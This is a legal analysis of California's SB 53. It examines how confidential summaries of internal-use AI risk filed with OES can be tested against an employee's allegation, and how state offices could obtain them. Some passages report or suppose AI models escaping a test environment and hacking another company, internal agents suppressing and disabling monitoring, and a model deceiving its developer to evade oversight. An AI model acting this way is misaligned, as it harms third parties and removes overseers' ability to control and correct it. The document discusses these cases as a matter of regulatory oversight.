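# Testing an insider's allegation against the internal-use risk summaries that AI developers file with California

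## What California receives, and from whom

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is a California statute on catastrophic risk from the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The companies it covers choose their own methods of assessing and reducing risk, but they must publish an account of those methods (the frontier AI framework) and report certain other matters to the state in confidence. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text in an unofficial copy. The developers' duties are in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code, and a new chapter of the Labor Code protects certain employees who report dangers or violations.

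A large developer must periodically send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. One of its employees may tell the Attorney General something quite different about that risk.

### Why internal use can carry risk

The Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use a new model on its own code and experiments indefinitely without publishing a report. During that time, the model may operate close to what the developer most needs to protect, such as the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) and the software that monitors the model's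 behaviour.

In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the summaries on the ground that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". The committee relied on an expert group that Newsom had convened, which warned that sufficiently capable systems may become deceptive and evade oversight.

In 2025 that was largely a forecast. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing two models, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the attack, he also pointed to the company's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company had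 been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The October example is plainly internal use. The July one is arguable, because the Act defines "deploy" but not "internal use," and a developer could maintain that a test in a sealed environment is evaluation and not use.

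### Who has to file

Only large frontier developers must file the summaries. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A research laboratory with little revenue of its own can therefore still count as large if it belongs to a high-revenue group.

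Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that roughly five to eight companies are covered, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This is an outside estimate, since the Act does not provide for a public register of covered companies and outsiders often cannot check training compute. The Legislature seems to have seen this difficulty. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend any updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

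An analyst testing an allegation first needs to know whether the developer's revenue is above the threshold, because only frontier developers above it file internal-use summaries. A frontier developer below it must still report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the analyst will have no summary to compare with the employee's account.

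### What counts as catastrophic risk

Under section 22757.11(c), a catastrophic risk must be both foreseeable and material, and it must come from a frontier developer's developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The risk is that one of these activities will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does any of the following:

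- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engages, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretence) if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its frontier developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. "Property" covers both tangible and intangible property, but under section 22757.16 a loss of equity value is not damage to property, so a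 fall in a company's share price after an incident does not count towards the $1 billion.

The definition is demanding, but it concerns risk, which can exist before any harm has occurred. An agent that escapes a test environment and does a few thousand dollars' worth of damage has not caused a catastrophe. The episode may still be good evidence of a foreseeable and material risk of one, if the same behaviour in a more capable model, or against a target where more harm is possible, could plausibly cross the threshold. Much of the potential disagreement between an employee and a developer concerns this judgement, since both may accept the same facts and differ only on whether they amount to catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

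The two halves of the Act also cover different models. The Labor Code chapter repeats the definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", which has no compute threshold. An employee of a frontier developer may therefore make a protected report about a smaller model, while the developer's summary has to cover only internal use of its frontier models. In that case, the report and the summary can differ without either being wrong.

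### The three streams of information

Three kinds of document reach the state under SB 53, from different senders and at different times.

| | Sender | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developer | OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to OES in writing |
| Critical safety incident report | Any frontier developer; members of the public may also report | OES | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident |
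| Employee report | Covered employee | Attorney General (the employee may instead go to a federal authority or an authorised person inside the company) | None |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that an expert panel recommended cutting the 15-day period to 48 hours.

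The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of model weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the bar for reporting as high for this reason, which is fair for most incidents, but it omits the fourth kind, which requires no injury. A developer must report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the kind of incident most likely to arise in internal use, and the OES reporting form must ask whether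 internal use was involved. A dated incident report can therefore serve as a third document alongside the summary and the employee's account.

Employee reports reach the state by a separate route. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a company's staff. SB 53 protects covered employees who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the developer's duties under the Act. A materially false summary would itself be a violation, so a covered employee can report the summary as well as the danger. Other employees who report violations are still protected by California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Covered employees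 may use the Attorney General's existing hotline. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An allegation may therefore already be documented inside the company before it reaches the state.

OES receives both streams through a single portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the OES unit that coordinates the state's cybersecurity work. Cal OES's public page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, says the portal accepts critical safety incident reports and periodic summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It lists no option for an employee report under the Labor Code. An employee could use the portal as a member of the public, but only to report an event that meets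 the definition of a critical safety incident.

OES must review developers' incident reports. From 1 January 2027, it must publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one on employee reports. The Act does not require OES to review the internal-use summaries or to publish anything about them, even in aggregate. Incident reports, employee reports and internal-use summaries are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, and OES must restrict access to reports on internal use to personnel with a specific need to know. Outsiders can therefore judge how detailed the summaries are only from indirect evidence.

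### How the summaries came about

The summaries became confidential late in the drafting of SB 53. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training and undergo independent audits. He then convened the expert group, whose report of June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. The Assembly privacy committee's *SB 53* analysis of July 2025 describes a version that would have required large developers to publish on their own websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule stated in their safety protocols. Incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General's office, which would also have received employee reports and brought any enforcement action.

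Amendments of 5 September 2025 removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure and substituted confidential summaries to OES. They exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances from the ban on false or misleading statements, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped the independent audits due to begin in 2030, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and narrowed several kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The committee's September analysis lists these amendments as changes made "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

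The enacted version also requires less record-keeping than the July text did. Under the July text, a developer could redact its published internal-use reports, but it had to describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. The enacted version applies those duties only to documents that a developer publishes, and summaries go to OES privately. On the wording of the Act, a developer may therefore leave material out of a summary without marking the gap, and the five-year rule does not require it to keep what it left out. Other law may still require it to preserve documents, e.g. once litigation is expected.

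The Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), reproduces a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations criticized the amended bill. They called reporting every three months unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries. They also objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. Anthropic supported the bill and listed the confidential summaries among the practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed in some form. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

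Confidentiality could make a summary more informative, since a developer may be willing to tell a state office things about its security that it would never put on a website. The drafters could reasonably have hoped for that. But the change removed readers who might have noticed an error, including the company's own staff, who could have compared a published assessment with what they saw at work. Finding errors is now left to state officials, who have the developer's summary and, occasionally, an allegation from an employee who may never have read it. Can they use either one to prove the other false?

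## What a summary has to say

Whether an employee's account can contradict a summary depends first on how much the developer has to put in it. The whole duty is in one sentence, subdivision (d) of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must send OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from the "internal use" of its frontier models. It must do so every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it sets and communicates to OES in writing.

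Almost every phrase in that sentence leaves the developer some choice, and the legislative record does little to clarify the meaning. The digest in the California Legislature's final bill and the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection both repeat the wording without explaining it. Any interpretation must therefore rely mostly on the text and on how the rest of the Act uses the same words.

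### A summary of any assessment

The Act does not list what a summary must contain, although it is more specific about other documents. OES's form for reporting critical safety incidents must cover, among other things, the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. When a large developer releases a model, its transparency report must summarise the risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps taken under the framework.

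This contrast gives a developer only a weak argument for sending OES a description of the assessment without the results. The Legislature did name results separately where it wanted them, but a summary that leaves out the conclusion hardly summarises the assessment in any ordinary sense. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) also penalises a large developer that fails to transmit a "compliant document", which implies that a filing can contain too little to comply. But the contrast probably helps a developer that sends OES little more than a conclusion, e.g. a sentence reporting that it assessed the risk from internal use and found it low. OES would not learn from that which models the developer had assessed, how it had tested them or which safeguards it was relying on.

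The ambiguity in "any" matters more. It can mean "every", so that a developer with five assessments must send OES a summary of all five, including one whose conclusions management rejected. It can also mean "if any", so that a developer with no assessment need not send anything. The two readings are compatible, and subdivision (d) does not itself require anyone to carry out an assessment. When OES has no summary on file, an analyst therefore cannot tell from subdivision (d) alone whether the developer broke the law or had nothing to summarise. A statement from the developer that it had made no assessment would settle the matter, but the Act does not require one.

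The Legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A court could cite them against a developer that avoided filing by declining to look for risk. But findings do not create duties, and this one is hard to reconcile with a provision that does not standardise reporting.

A developer would find it hard to argue that an assessment which found no catastrophic risk was not an assessment "of catastrophic risk". Section 22757.13 requires OES to set up a channel for summaries of assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", and a developer that looks for such a risk and finds none has still assessed the potential for it.

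### What counts as internal use

The Act does not define internal use. Some cases clearly qualify, such as engineers writing code with an unreleased model or an agent running experiments on the company's servers. Training runs are harder to classify. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities. If "use" has the same meaning in subdivision (d), training counts as development rather than use, and a developer need not summarise an assessment of what might go wrong during training.

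There is also an argument that training counts as internal use. In reinforcement learning, a model may now act for long periods with real tools and receive rewards for the results, so the developer is running the model as well as building it. Under the framework duties, circumvention of oversight is also a risk of internal use, and a model can circumvent oversight during training. Still, the list of four activities is the clearest evidence in the text of what internal use covers, and a developer that left training out of its summary would have a respectable defence.

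Whether evaluations count as internal use is a closer question. They too look like part of development, but the drafters explicitly excluded some evaluations elsewhere. A model's deception of its developer is not a critical safety incident if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Subdivision (d) contains no such exclusion, which suggests that an evaluation can count as internal use, at least where the model has access to systems that matter.

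Outside readers have mostly taken internal use to mean using models for ordinary work. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it described the summaries as covering risk from "the use of internally-deployed models". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained the internal-use provisions in terms of models that only a company's employees use. Neither description fits a partly trained model in a test environment very well.

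It can also be unclear whether a summary has to cover access by people who work for a developer but are not its employees. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the contractors' main task was to help develop or evaluate the models, their access was not deployment, but it is an open question whether it was internal use. An analyst with an allegation about such access should not assume that the developer thought it belonged in the summary.

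Subdivision (d) covers only a developer's internal use of "its" frontier models, so a company whose engineers rely on a competitor's model does not have to send OES a summary of the risk from that use.

### The filing schedule

Three months is only the default. The Act does not require OES to approve a different schedule chosen by the developer, and it gives no test for whether that schedule is reasonable. Guides for companies differ over how much freedom this gives. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* tells general counsel to expect a filing every three months and does not mention the alternative. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* says developers can file every three months or at another frequency they specify, but leaves out the word "reasonable". Under the statute, the developer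 chooses the schedule, but the state can object afterwards.

The developer sets out its schedule for filing summaries in a letter to California's Office of Emergency Services. The earlier bill, as described in a California Legislature analysis, put the schedule in the developer's published safety protocol. Because the letter is not published, outsiders and most employees cannot tell whether a filing is late. An analyst should get the letter before drawing conclusions from a missing summary.

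The sentence ends with the words "with written updates, as appropriate". These are more naturally read as updates to the schedule, since the phrase directly follows the duty to communicate the schedule in writing. They could also be updates to the summary, in which case a developer whose internal use changed sharply between filings would have to send OES a supplement. That reading would make the summaries far more useful, but the grammar makes it less plausible, and the state would be unwise to base a penalty on it alone.

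The Act also does not fix the period that a summary must cover. A developer could file on the last day of a quarter and describe its position a month earlier. Unless the summary gives a cut-off date, an analyst cannot tell whether an event is missing because the developer left it out or because it happened after the cut-off.

### Whether OES has filled the gaps

In May 2026, Cal OES's public page on the Act linked to the filing portal and quoted subdivision (d) in full, but gave no template, list of contents or guidance on what a summary should cover. The portal may have further requirements that appear only after a developer logs in, but the page listed no fields. Earlier in the year, Mondaq reported that OES was offering only contact details while it prepared the portal. The earliest summaries may therefore have no common form.

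OES has little explicit power to impose a template for the summaries. The Act expressly authorises it to adopt regulations only to designate federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for California's. A developer that opted for the federal rules would satisfy section 22757.13, which governs incident reports, but would still owe summaries under section 22757.12. The September 2025 amendments also removed the Attorney General's proposed power to change by regulation which developers are covered. OES could still publish a voluntary template, and developers might well follow it, but the Act does not make it a violation to depart from one.

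Legislation could change what a summary has to say. In September 2026, Newsom told OES and the Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments to state law by 16 November. The topics CalMatters listed included outside evaluators, independent verification of frameworks and a wider range of reportable incidents, but not the contents of internal-use summaries. The state published its recommendations on 18 November. They propose safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). They are proposals for new law and do not govern summaries that developers have already filed.

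Even the published frameworks have no settled standard of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists their level of detail among the design choices California is making as implementation begins.

### How the framework duties narrow the gaps

Two of the ten topics that a developer must address in its frontier AI framework concern internal use. Under paragraph (a)(4), it must describe how it reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Under paragraph (a)(10), it must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must then comply with its framework, and it faces a separate penalty if it does not.

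These duties can close the "if any" gap. Suppose a developer states in its framework that it assesses every frontier model before its staff use it widely. It must then make the assessment, and subdivision (d) requires a summary of it. If a model is in wide internal use and the state has not received a summary when one is due, the developer has either skipped the assessment or failed to report it. Either is a violation, so the state would not need to know at the outset which one had occurred.

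How much this helps depends on what the developer has promised. The Act requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but lets it choose the approach. The Carnegie Endowment reads the duty more strictly, saying that before extensive internal use, the framework must explain which assessments and mitigations are in place and why the company considers them adequate. The drafters may have hoped for that, but paragraph (a)(4) requires only an account of how the developer reviews adequacy. A company could write that it assesses internal use where it judges this appropriate, and a missing summary would again prove little. The Act doesn't define "extensively" either, so a pilot with twenty engineers might fall outside paragraph (a)(4), although paragraph (a)(10) applies to internal use of any size.

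Developers also change their frameworks, and they must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. An analyst should compare a summary with the framework version in force when the developer filed the summary, since the developer may have committed to more or less in a later version.

### What the developers publish about their own practice

Because the summaries are confidential, the developers' public documents are only indirect evidence of what OES receives. But they show which assessments a company has committed to making, and so which summaries the state should expect.

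OpenAI commits to fairly little on internal use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its SB 53 framework and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's risk assessment process covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI does not specify the cases. Paragraph (a)(10) is wider, since it gives circumvention as one example of the risk from internal use. An employee who used an unreleased model to help build a biological weapon would create such a risk even if the model did not evade oversight. OpenAI might answer that the paragraph requires it only to describe its approach, and that it has done so. In that case, an analyst could not infer from the framework that OpenAI has assessed the weapons risk from internal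 use.

The framework does not mention OES or internal-use summaries. Its passage on external reporting covers only incidents, and OpenAI records its assessment results in model reports, which it treats as its transparency reports under SB 53. But OpenAI does commit to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If OpenAI has approved a model for internal use under this process, that document is an obvious one for an analyst to look for.

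xAI's framework raises a problem of timing. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, declared that it complied with SB 53. Its successor, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and promises a full risk assessment of the company's frontier models at least once a year. xAI "may" carry out smaller evaluations when certain triggers occur, among them a use or integration of a model in its own systems that materially increases risk. It also undertakes to proceed with a model's development or use only if it judges the risks acceptable, which on a natural reading includes internal use. Its sections on risk management and incident reporting do not mention a periodic summary for OES. If a developer makes one full assessment a year, its quarterly filings may all summarise the same assessment, or it may conclude that in three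 quarters out of four it has nothing new to summarise.

Anthropic publishes much more about internal risk, but largely under a policy that is not its SB 53 framework. Anthropic states in its *Transparency Hub*, updated in July 2026, that its Frontier Compliance Framework serves SB 53 and its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Anthropic said when it published the compliance framework that the document covers sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It issues its detailed Risk Reports every three to six months under the voluntary policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the reports' scope, timing, contents, redaction and external review. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not in itself breach Anthropic's duty to comply with its SB 53 framework. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk in a Risk Report would still come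 under the false-statement rule.

A detailed summary could draw on material in the reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, begins with sabotage and describes the relevant models, their capabilities and the findings about their behaviour. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August report is 186 pages long and discloses an unreleased model, Model 2, that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web adds that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 and now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic describes the reports in its *Transparency Hub* but does not connect them there with its filings to OES. The company may send OES a condensed Risk Report or only a paragraph.

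There is less evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta, and it is second-hand. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, grades AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index credits Google DeepMind with extending its Frontier Safety Framework to internal deployment, and Meta with a more detailed framework. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. These findings don't show how often either company assesses internal use or what it files, so an analyst would have to start from the companies' own frameworks. The institute recommends that another developer evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". If a developer assesses them afterwards, staff may use a model for weeks before there is anything to summarise.

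A developer could describe its filings publicly without disclosing their contents. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for developers that puts internal-use risk reports under a separate heading from reports on released models.

### A new internal use between two filings

An example with dates shows the gaps in the schedule. Suppose a developer files a summary on 30 June that covers coding agents whose work engineers review. On 5 July the developer gives a new, unreleased model access to the company's monitoring software and lets it run experiments overnight without review. On 20 July a covered employee tells the Attorney General that nobody has assessed what the model could do with that access.

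| Date | What the state holds on a three-month schedule | What it holds on a six-month schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | A summary covering the coding agents | The same |
| 5 July | Nothing about the new use | Nothing about the new use |
| 20 July | The June summary (OES) and the employee report (Attorney General) | The same |
| 30 September | A second summary, which must cover the new use if the developer has assessed it | Still only the June summary and the employee report |
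| 31 December | A third summary | A second summary, the first that could cover the new use |

The new use can run for 87 days on the default schedule, or 179 days on a six-month schedule, before the developer has to mention it in a summary. In either case, the employee's allegation does not contradict the June summary, because the new use had not begun when the developer filed it. If the employee is right that there was no assessment, the developer may also omit the new use from its September summary without breaching subdivision (d). The state would then have to check whether the developer had promised in its framework to assess this kind of use before it began.

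The date of the decision may matter more than the date the use began. A company is unlikely to hand over its monitoring software on 5 July without having discussed it in June. If the new use was extensive, paragraph (a)(4) required the developer to have a process for reviewing its assessments and safeguards as part of that decision. Suppose the review included an assessment of the new model that staff finished on 26 June, four days before the developer filed. If "any" means "every", the developer should have summarised that assessment. The developer might reply that its summary covered the period only to the end of May. A lag of that length would not be unusual. Anthropic's August Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July.

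Other duties could bring information to the state sooner. If the model deceived the developer to disable the monitoring, and the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have 15 days from discovery to file an incident report. If the developer released the model to customers in August, it would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release. But if the model stays inside the company and causes no reportable incident, the employee may be the state's only source until the next filing.

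A developer and the state could disagree about whether six months is a "reasonable" interval. The developer could point to Anthropic's Risk Reports, which may be six months apart, or to OpenAI, which decides every six months whether to update the model reports on its most capable models. The state could reply that the Legislature chose three months as the norm and that a company can change its use of a model within a day. The state's case would be stronger if the developer was already giving new models wide access to its own systems several times a year when it chose the longer interval.

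## Getting the employee's report and the summary into the same hands

If an employee's report seems to contradict a summary that the developer filed on time, someone has to read both to be sure. But the summary goes to OES, while SB 53's whistleblower chapter names only the Attorney General and federal authorities as outside recipients of an employee's report. Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, so the office that would have to prove the summary false does not automatically receive it.

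The July 2025 version of the bill would have avoided this difficulty, because the Attorney General could have read each assessment on the developer's website.

### What each office may pass on

| | Office that receives it | Duty to review it under SB 53 | Express power to pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's incident report | OES | Yes | Yes |
| Employee report | Attorney General | None stated | Yes |
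| Internal-use summary | OES | None stated | None |

Section 22757.13(e) allows either office to send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The office must first "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. CalMatters (2025) wrote that legislators and the Governor will receive the incident reports, but the Act permits this without requiring it. Subdivision (e) does not mention the summaries.

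A stricter rule applies to the summaries. Under section 22757.13(b)(2), OES must limit access to reports related to internal use to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information" (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025, a copy of the Act as filed with the Secretary of State). The Act does not define the phrase, but in ordinary use it means that staff need a reason to see the particular document, so seniority alone is not enough. An allegation about one developer's filing for one quarter should be a sufficient reason, though a general wish to monitor the industry probably would not be.

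OES has to review only the incident reports, so it could hold a summary and an incident report that contradict each other without anyone noticing. An analyst in the Attorney General's office can't infer from OES's silence about a summary that someone there has checked it.

### Whether OES may show a summary to the Attorney General

The argument against sharing starts from subdivision (e), which expressly allows incident reports and employee reports to be passed on but omits reports of internal-use assessments. The next subdivision exempts all three from the Public Records Act, so the drafters evidently had all three in mind. The need-to-know rule also governs OES's own precautions, so "personnel" most naturally means OES staff. On this reading, OES may not give the Attorney General a summary, however good the reason.

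The argument for sharing relies more on how the Act is meant to work. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to transmit a "compliant document" or makes a false statement, and the Attorney General can hardly judge either without seeing what the developer sent. The Act, as reproduced in AGORA, also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. The drafters wrote "personnel" without adding "of the office", and a state lawyer investigating a particular summary has as specific a need to know as anyone.

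Subdivision (e) also supports sharing, because it lets OES send incident reports to other agencies. The need-to-know rule covers "any reports related to internal use", which seems to include incident reports about internal use. If so, the rule cannot confine every report it covers to OES staff. An opponent could answer that subdivision (e) creates an exception for incident reports and that no such exception exists for the summaries.

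The legislative history helps only a little. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the amendments let OES share "reports" with relevant state departments, and that internal-use reports remained "shielded from public disclosure". This suggests that the committee was worried about disclosure to the public, not to other state offices. But in its list of the bill's provisions, the same analysis describes the sharing power as covering only incident reports and employee reports.

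The case for sharing seems stronger. Subdivision (e) mainly covers informing legislators, the Governor and federal officials, and the drafters could have wanted to keep the summaries from those officials but not from the Attorney General, who alone can enforce the duty to file them. Still, an OES lawyer could reasonably hesitate, particularly because the Attorney General has another way to get the document.

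A summary shared with the Attorney General should remain exempt from public disclosure. The Public Records Act exemption covers an incident report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", but for internal-use reports, its wording does not require that a particular office hold the copy.

### Asking OES

The Attorney General can avoid the dispute at first by sending the employee's report to OES. Subdivision (e) expressly allows this, since OES is a state agency and is part of the Governor's office under section 8585 of the Government Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. OES staff could then compare the two documents without sending the summary outside the agency. They would still have to tell the Attorney General what they found, and a detailed answer would reveal part of the summary. An answer limited to whether the summary addresses a named model or safeguard would reveal much less.

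This route could reveal the employee's identity. An office deciding whether to pass on a report does not have to weigh the risk of identifying its author, although the Act requires the Attorney General to protect employees' confidentiality in the annual report. The hotline offers better protection. According to the committee's summary of section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, the Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority, and whichever office does the initial review must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential. A report that reached the Attorney General some other way may not have that protection. Before sending any report to OES, an analyst should remove details that could identify the employee, such as a job title or the names of people at a small meeting.

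If OES accepts that it may share summaries, the Attorney General can make a need-to-know request. The request should name the developer and the filing period, set out what the employee alleges, and cite the provision that the developer may have broken. Asking instead for every developer's summary for the quarter would hide which company the employee works for, but it would also make the need look less specific.

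The restriction may not cover everything an analyst needs. A developer's letter setting its filing schedule is not obviously a report related to internal use, and neither is OES's record of when filings arrived. These are worth requesting first because they would show whether a summary was due and whether the developer sent one.

OES could also act first by asking the Attorney General, who ordinarily serves as the lawyer for state agencies, for advice on whether a summary complies with the Act. The lawyer giving the advice would need to read the summary, but it is less clear whether that lawyer could then pass it to colleagues preparing a case. The two offices would benefit from settling this in writing beforehand.

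### Going to the company

The need-to-know rule binds OES, but it does not protect the developer's copy of the summary, or the assessment behind it, from a demand by the Attorney General.

The Attorney General would usually make such a demand under sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code. Section 11180 lets the head of a state department, which includes the Attorney General as head of the Department of Justice, investigate violations of law and matters within the department's jurisdiction. Under section 11181, a department head can subpoena documents and testimony and put written questions to a company without first filing a lawsuit. Section 11187 provides for a court order if the recipient refuses. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court required only that the agency have authority to make the inquiry, that the demand not be too indefinite and that the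 information be reasonably relevant.

An investigation into a possibly false summary should meet that test, since SB 53 makes the Attorney General responsible for enforcing the false-statement rule. Bonta has already served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The company said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

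OES is less well placed to issue its own subpoena. Section 8585 gives its director the powers of "a head of an office", whereas section 11180 refers to the head of each department. A developer could dispute that the investigative power in section 11180 extends to OES, and add that SB 53 gives OES no enforcement role over the summaries.

A subpoena to the company can also produce more than OES has. The Attorney General can ask for the summary as filed, earlier drafts, the schedule letter and every assessment of internal use from the period. The assessments matter most, because a summary can look complete to someone who hasn't seen them. The developer may withhold some material as privileged, such as legal advice about the filing. It has less reason to resist on confidentiality grounds, since section 11183 generally forbids officials to disclose confidential business information they obtain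 through these powers.

The drawback of a subpoena is that the developer learns of the investigation. If only six people knew about a particular assessment, a subpoena that names it may help the developer identify which of them reported it. A request for all internal-use assessments over a year reveals less, though the developer will take longer to answer it and may object to its breadth. It therefore usually makes sense for the Attorney General to approach OES first and go to the developer after learning what the summary covers, unless the developer might destroy the evidence in the meantime.

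### Whether the developer has to keep the assessment

SB 53 does not require a developer to keep an assessment after summarising it. It does require the developer to keep for five years whatever it redacts from published documents, which could help if the developer later releases the model and redacts the risk summaries in its transparency report. But an assessment of a model that is never released may not appear in any published document.

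SB 53 lacks two provisions that were in SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024. According to the committee's September analysis, SB 1047 would have required developers to retain the results of their pre-deployment assessments, and would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of the records kept under the bill.

Other sources of a duty to keep the assessment are less certain. If a developer promises in its framework to keep its assessments, it must do so. General law may require it to preserve documents once it expects litigation, and section 135 of the Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly destroy a document to keep it out of an authorised investigation. The last two duties may not begin until the developer knows that a lawsuit or investigation is coming. A developer that routinely deletes working papers after ninety days could therefore lose an assessment before the next summary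 is due, without breaking any rule in SB 53.

The state can reduce this risk with an early letter asking the developer to preserve its records, although the letter would alert the developer. The developer also has a reason to keep the assessment. If the Attorney General later shows that a statement in the summary was false, the developer will want to show that the statement was reasonable when made, which will be difficult without the assessment it was based on. The summary is safer because OES has a copy.

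### What an employee can know about a filing

Most employees of a large developer will never see the summary. The Act does not require the company to show it to staff, even those responsible for safety. Its readers are probably the people who carried out the assessment, the lawyers or compliance staff who condensed it, and the executives who approved it. The filings are confidential, so this is an inference from how companies usually divide such work.

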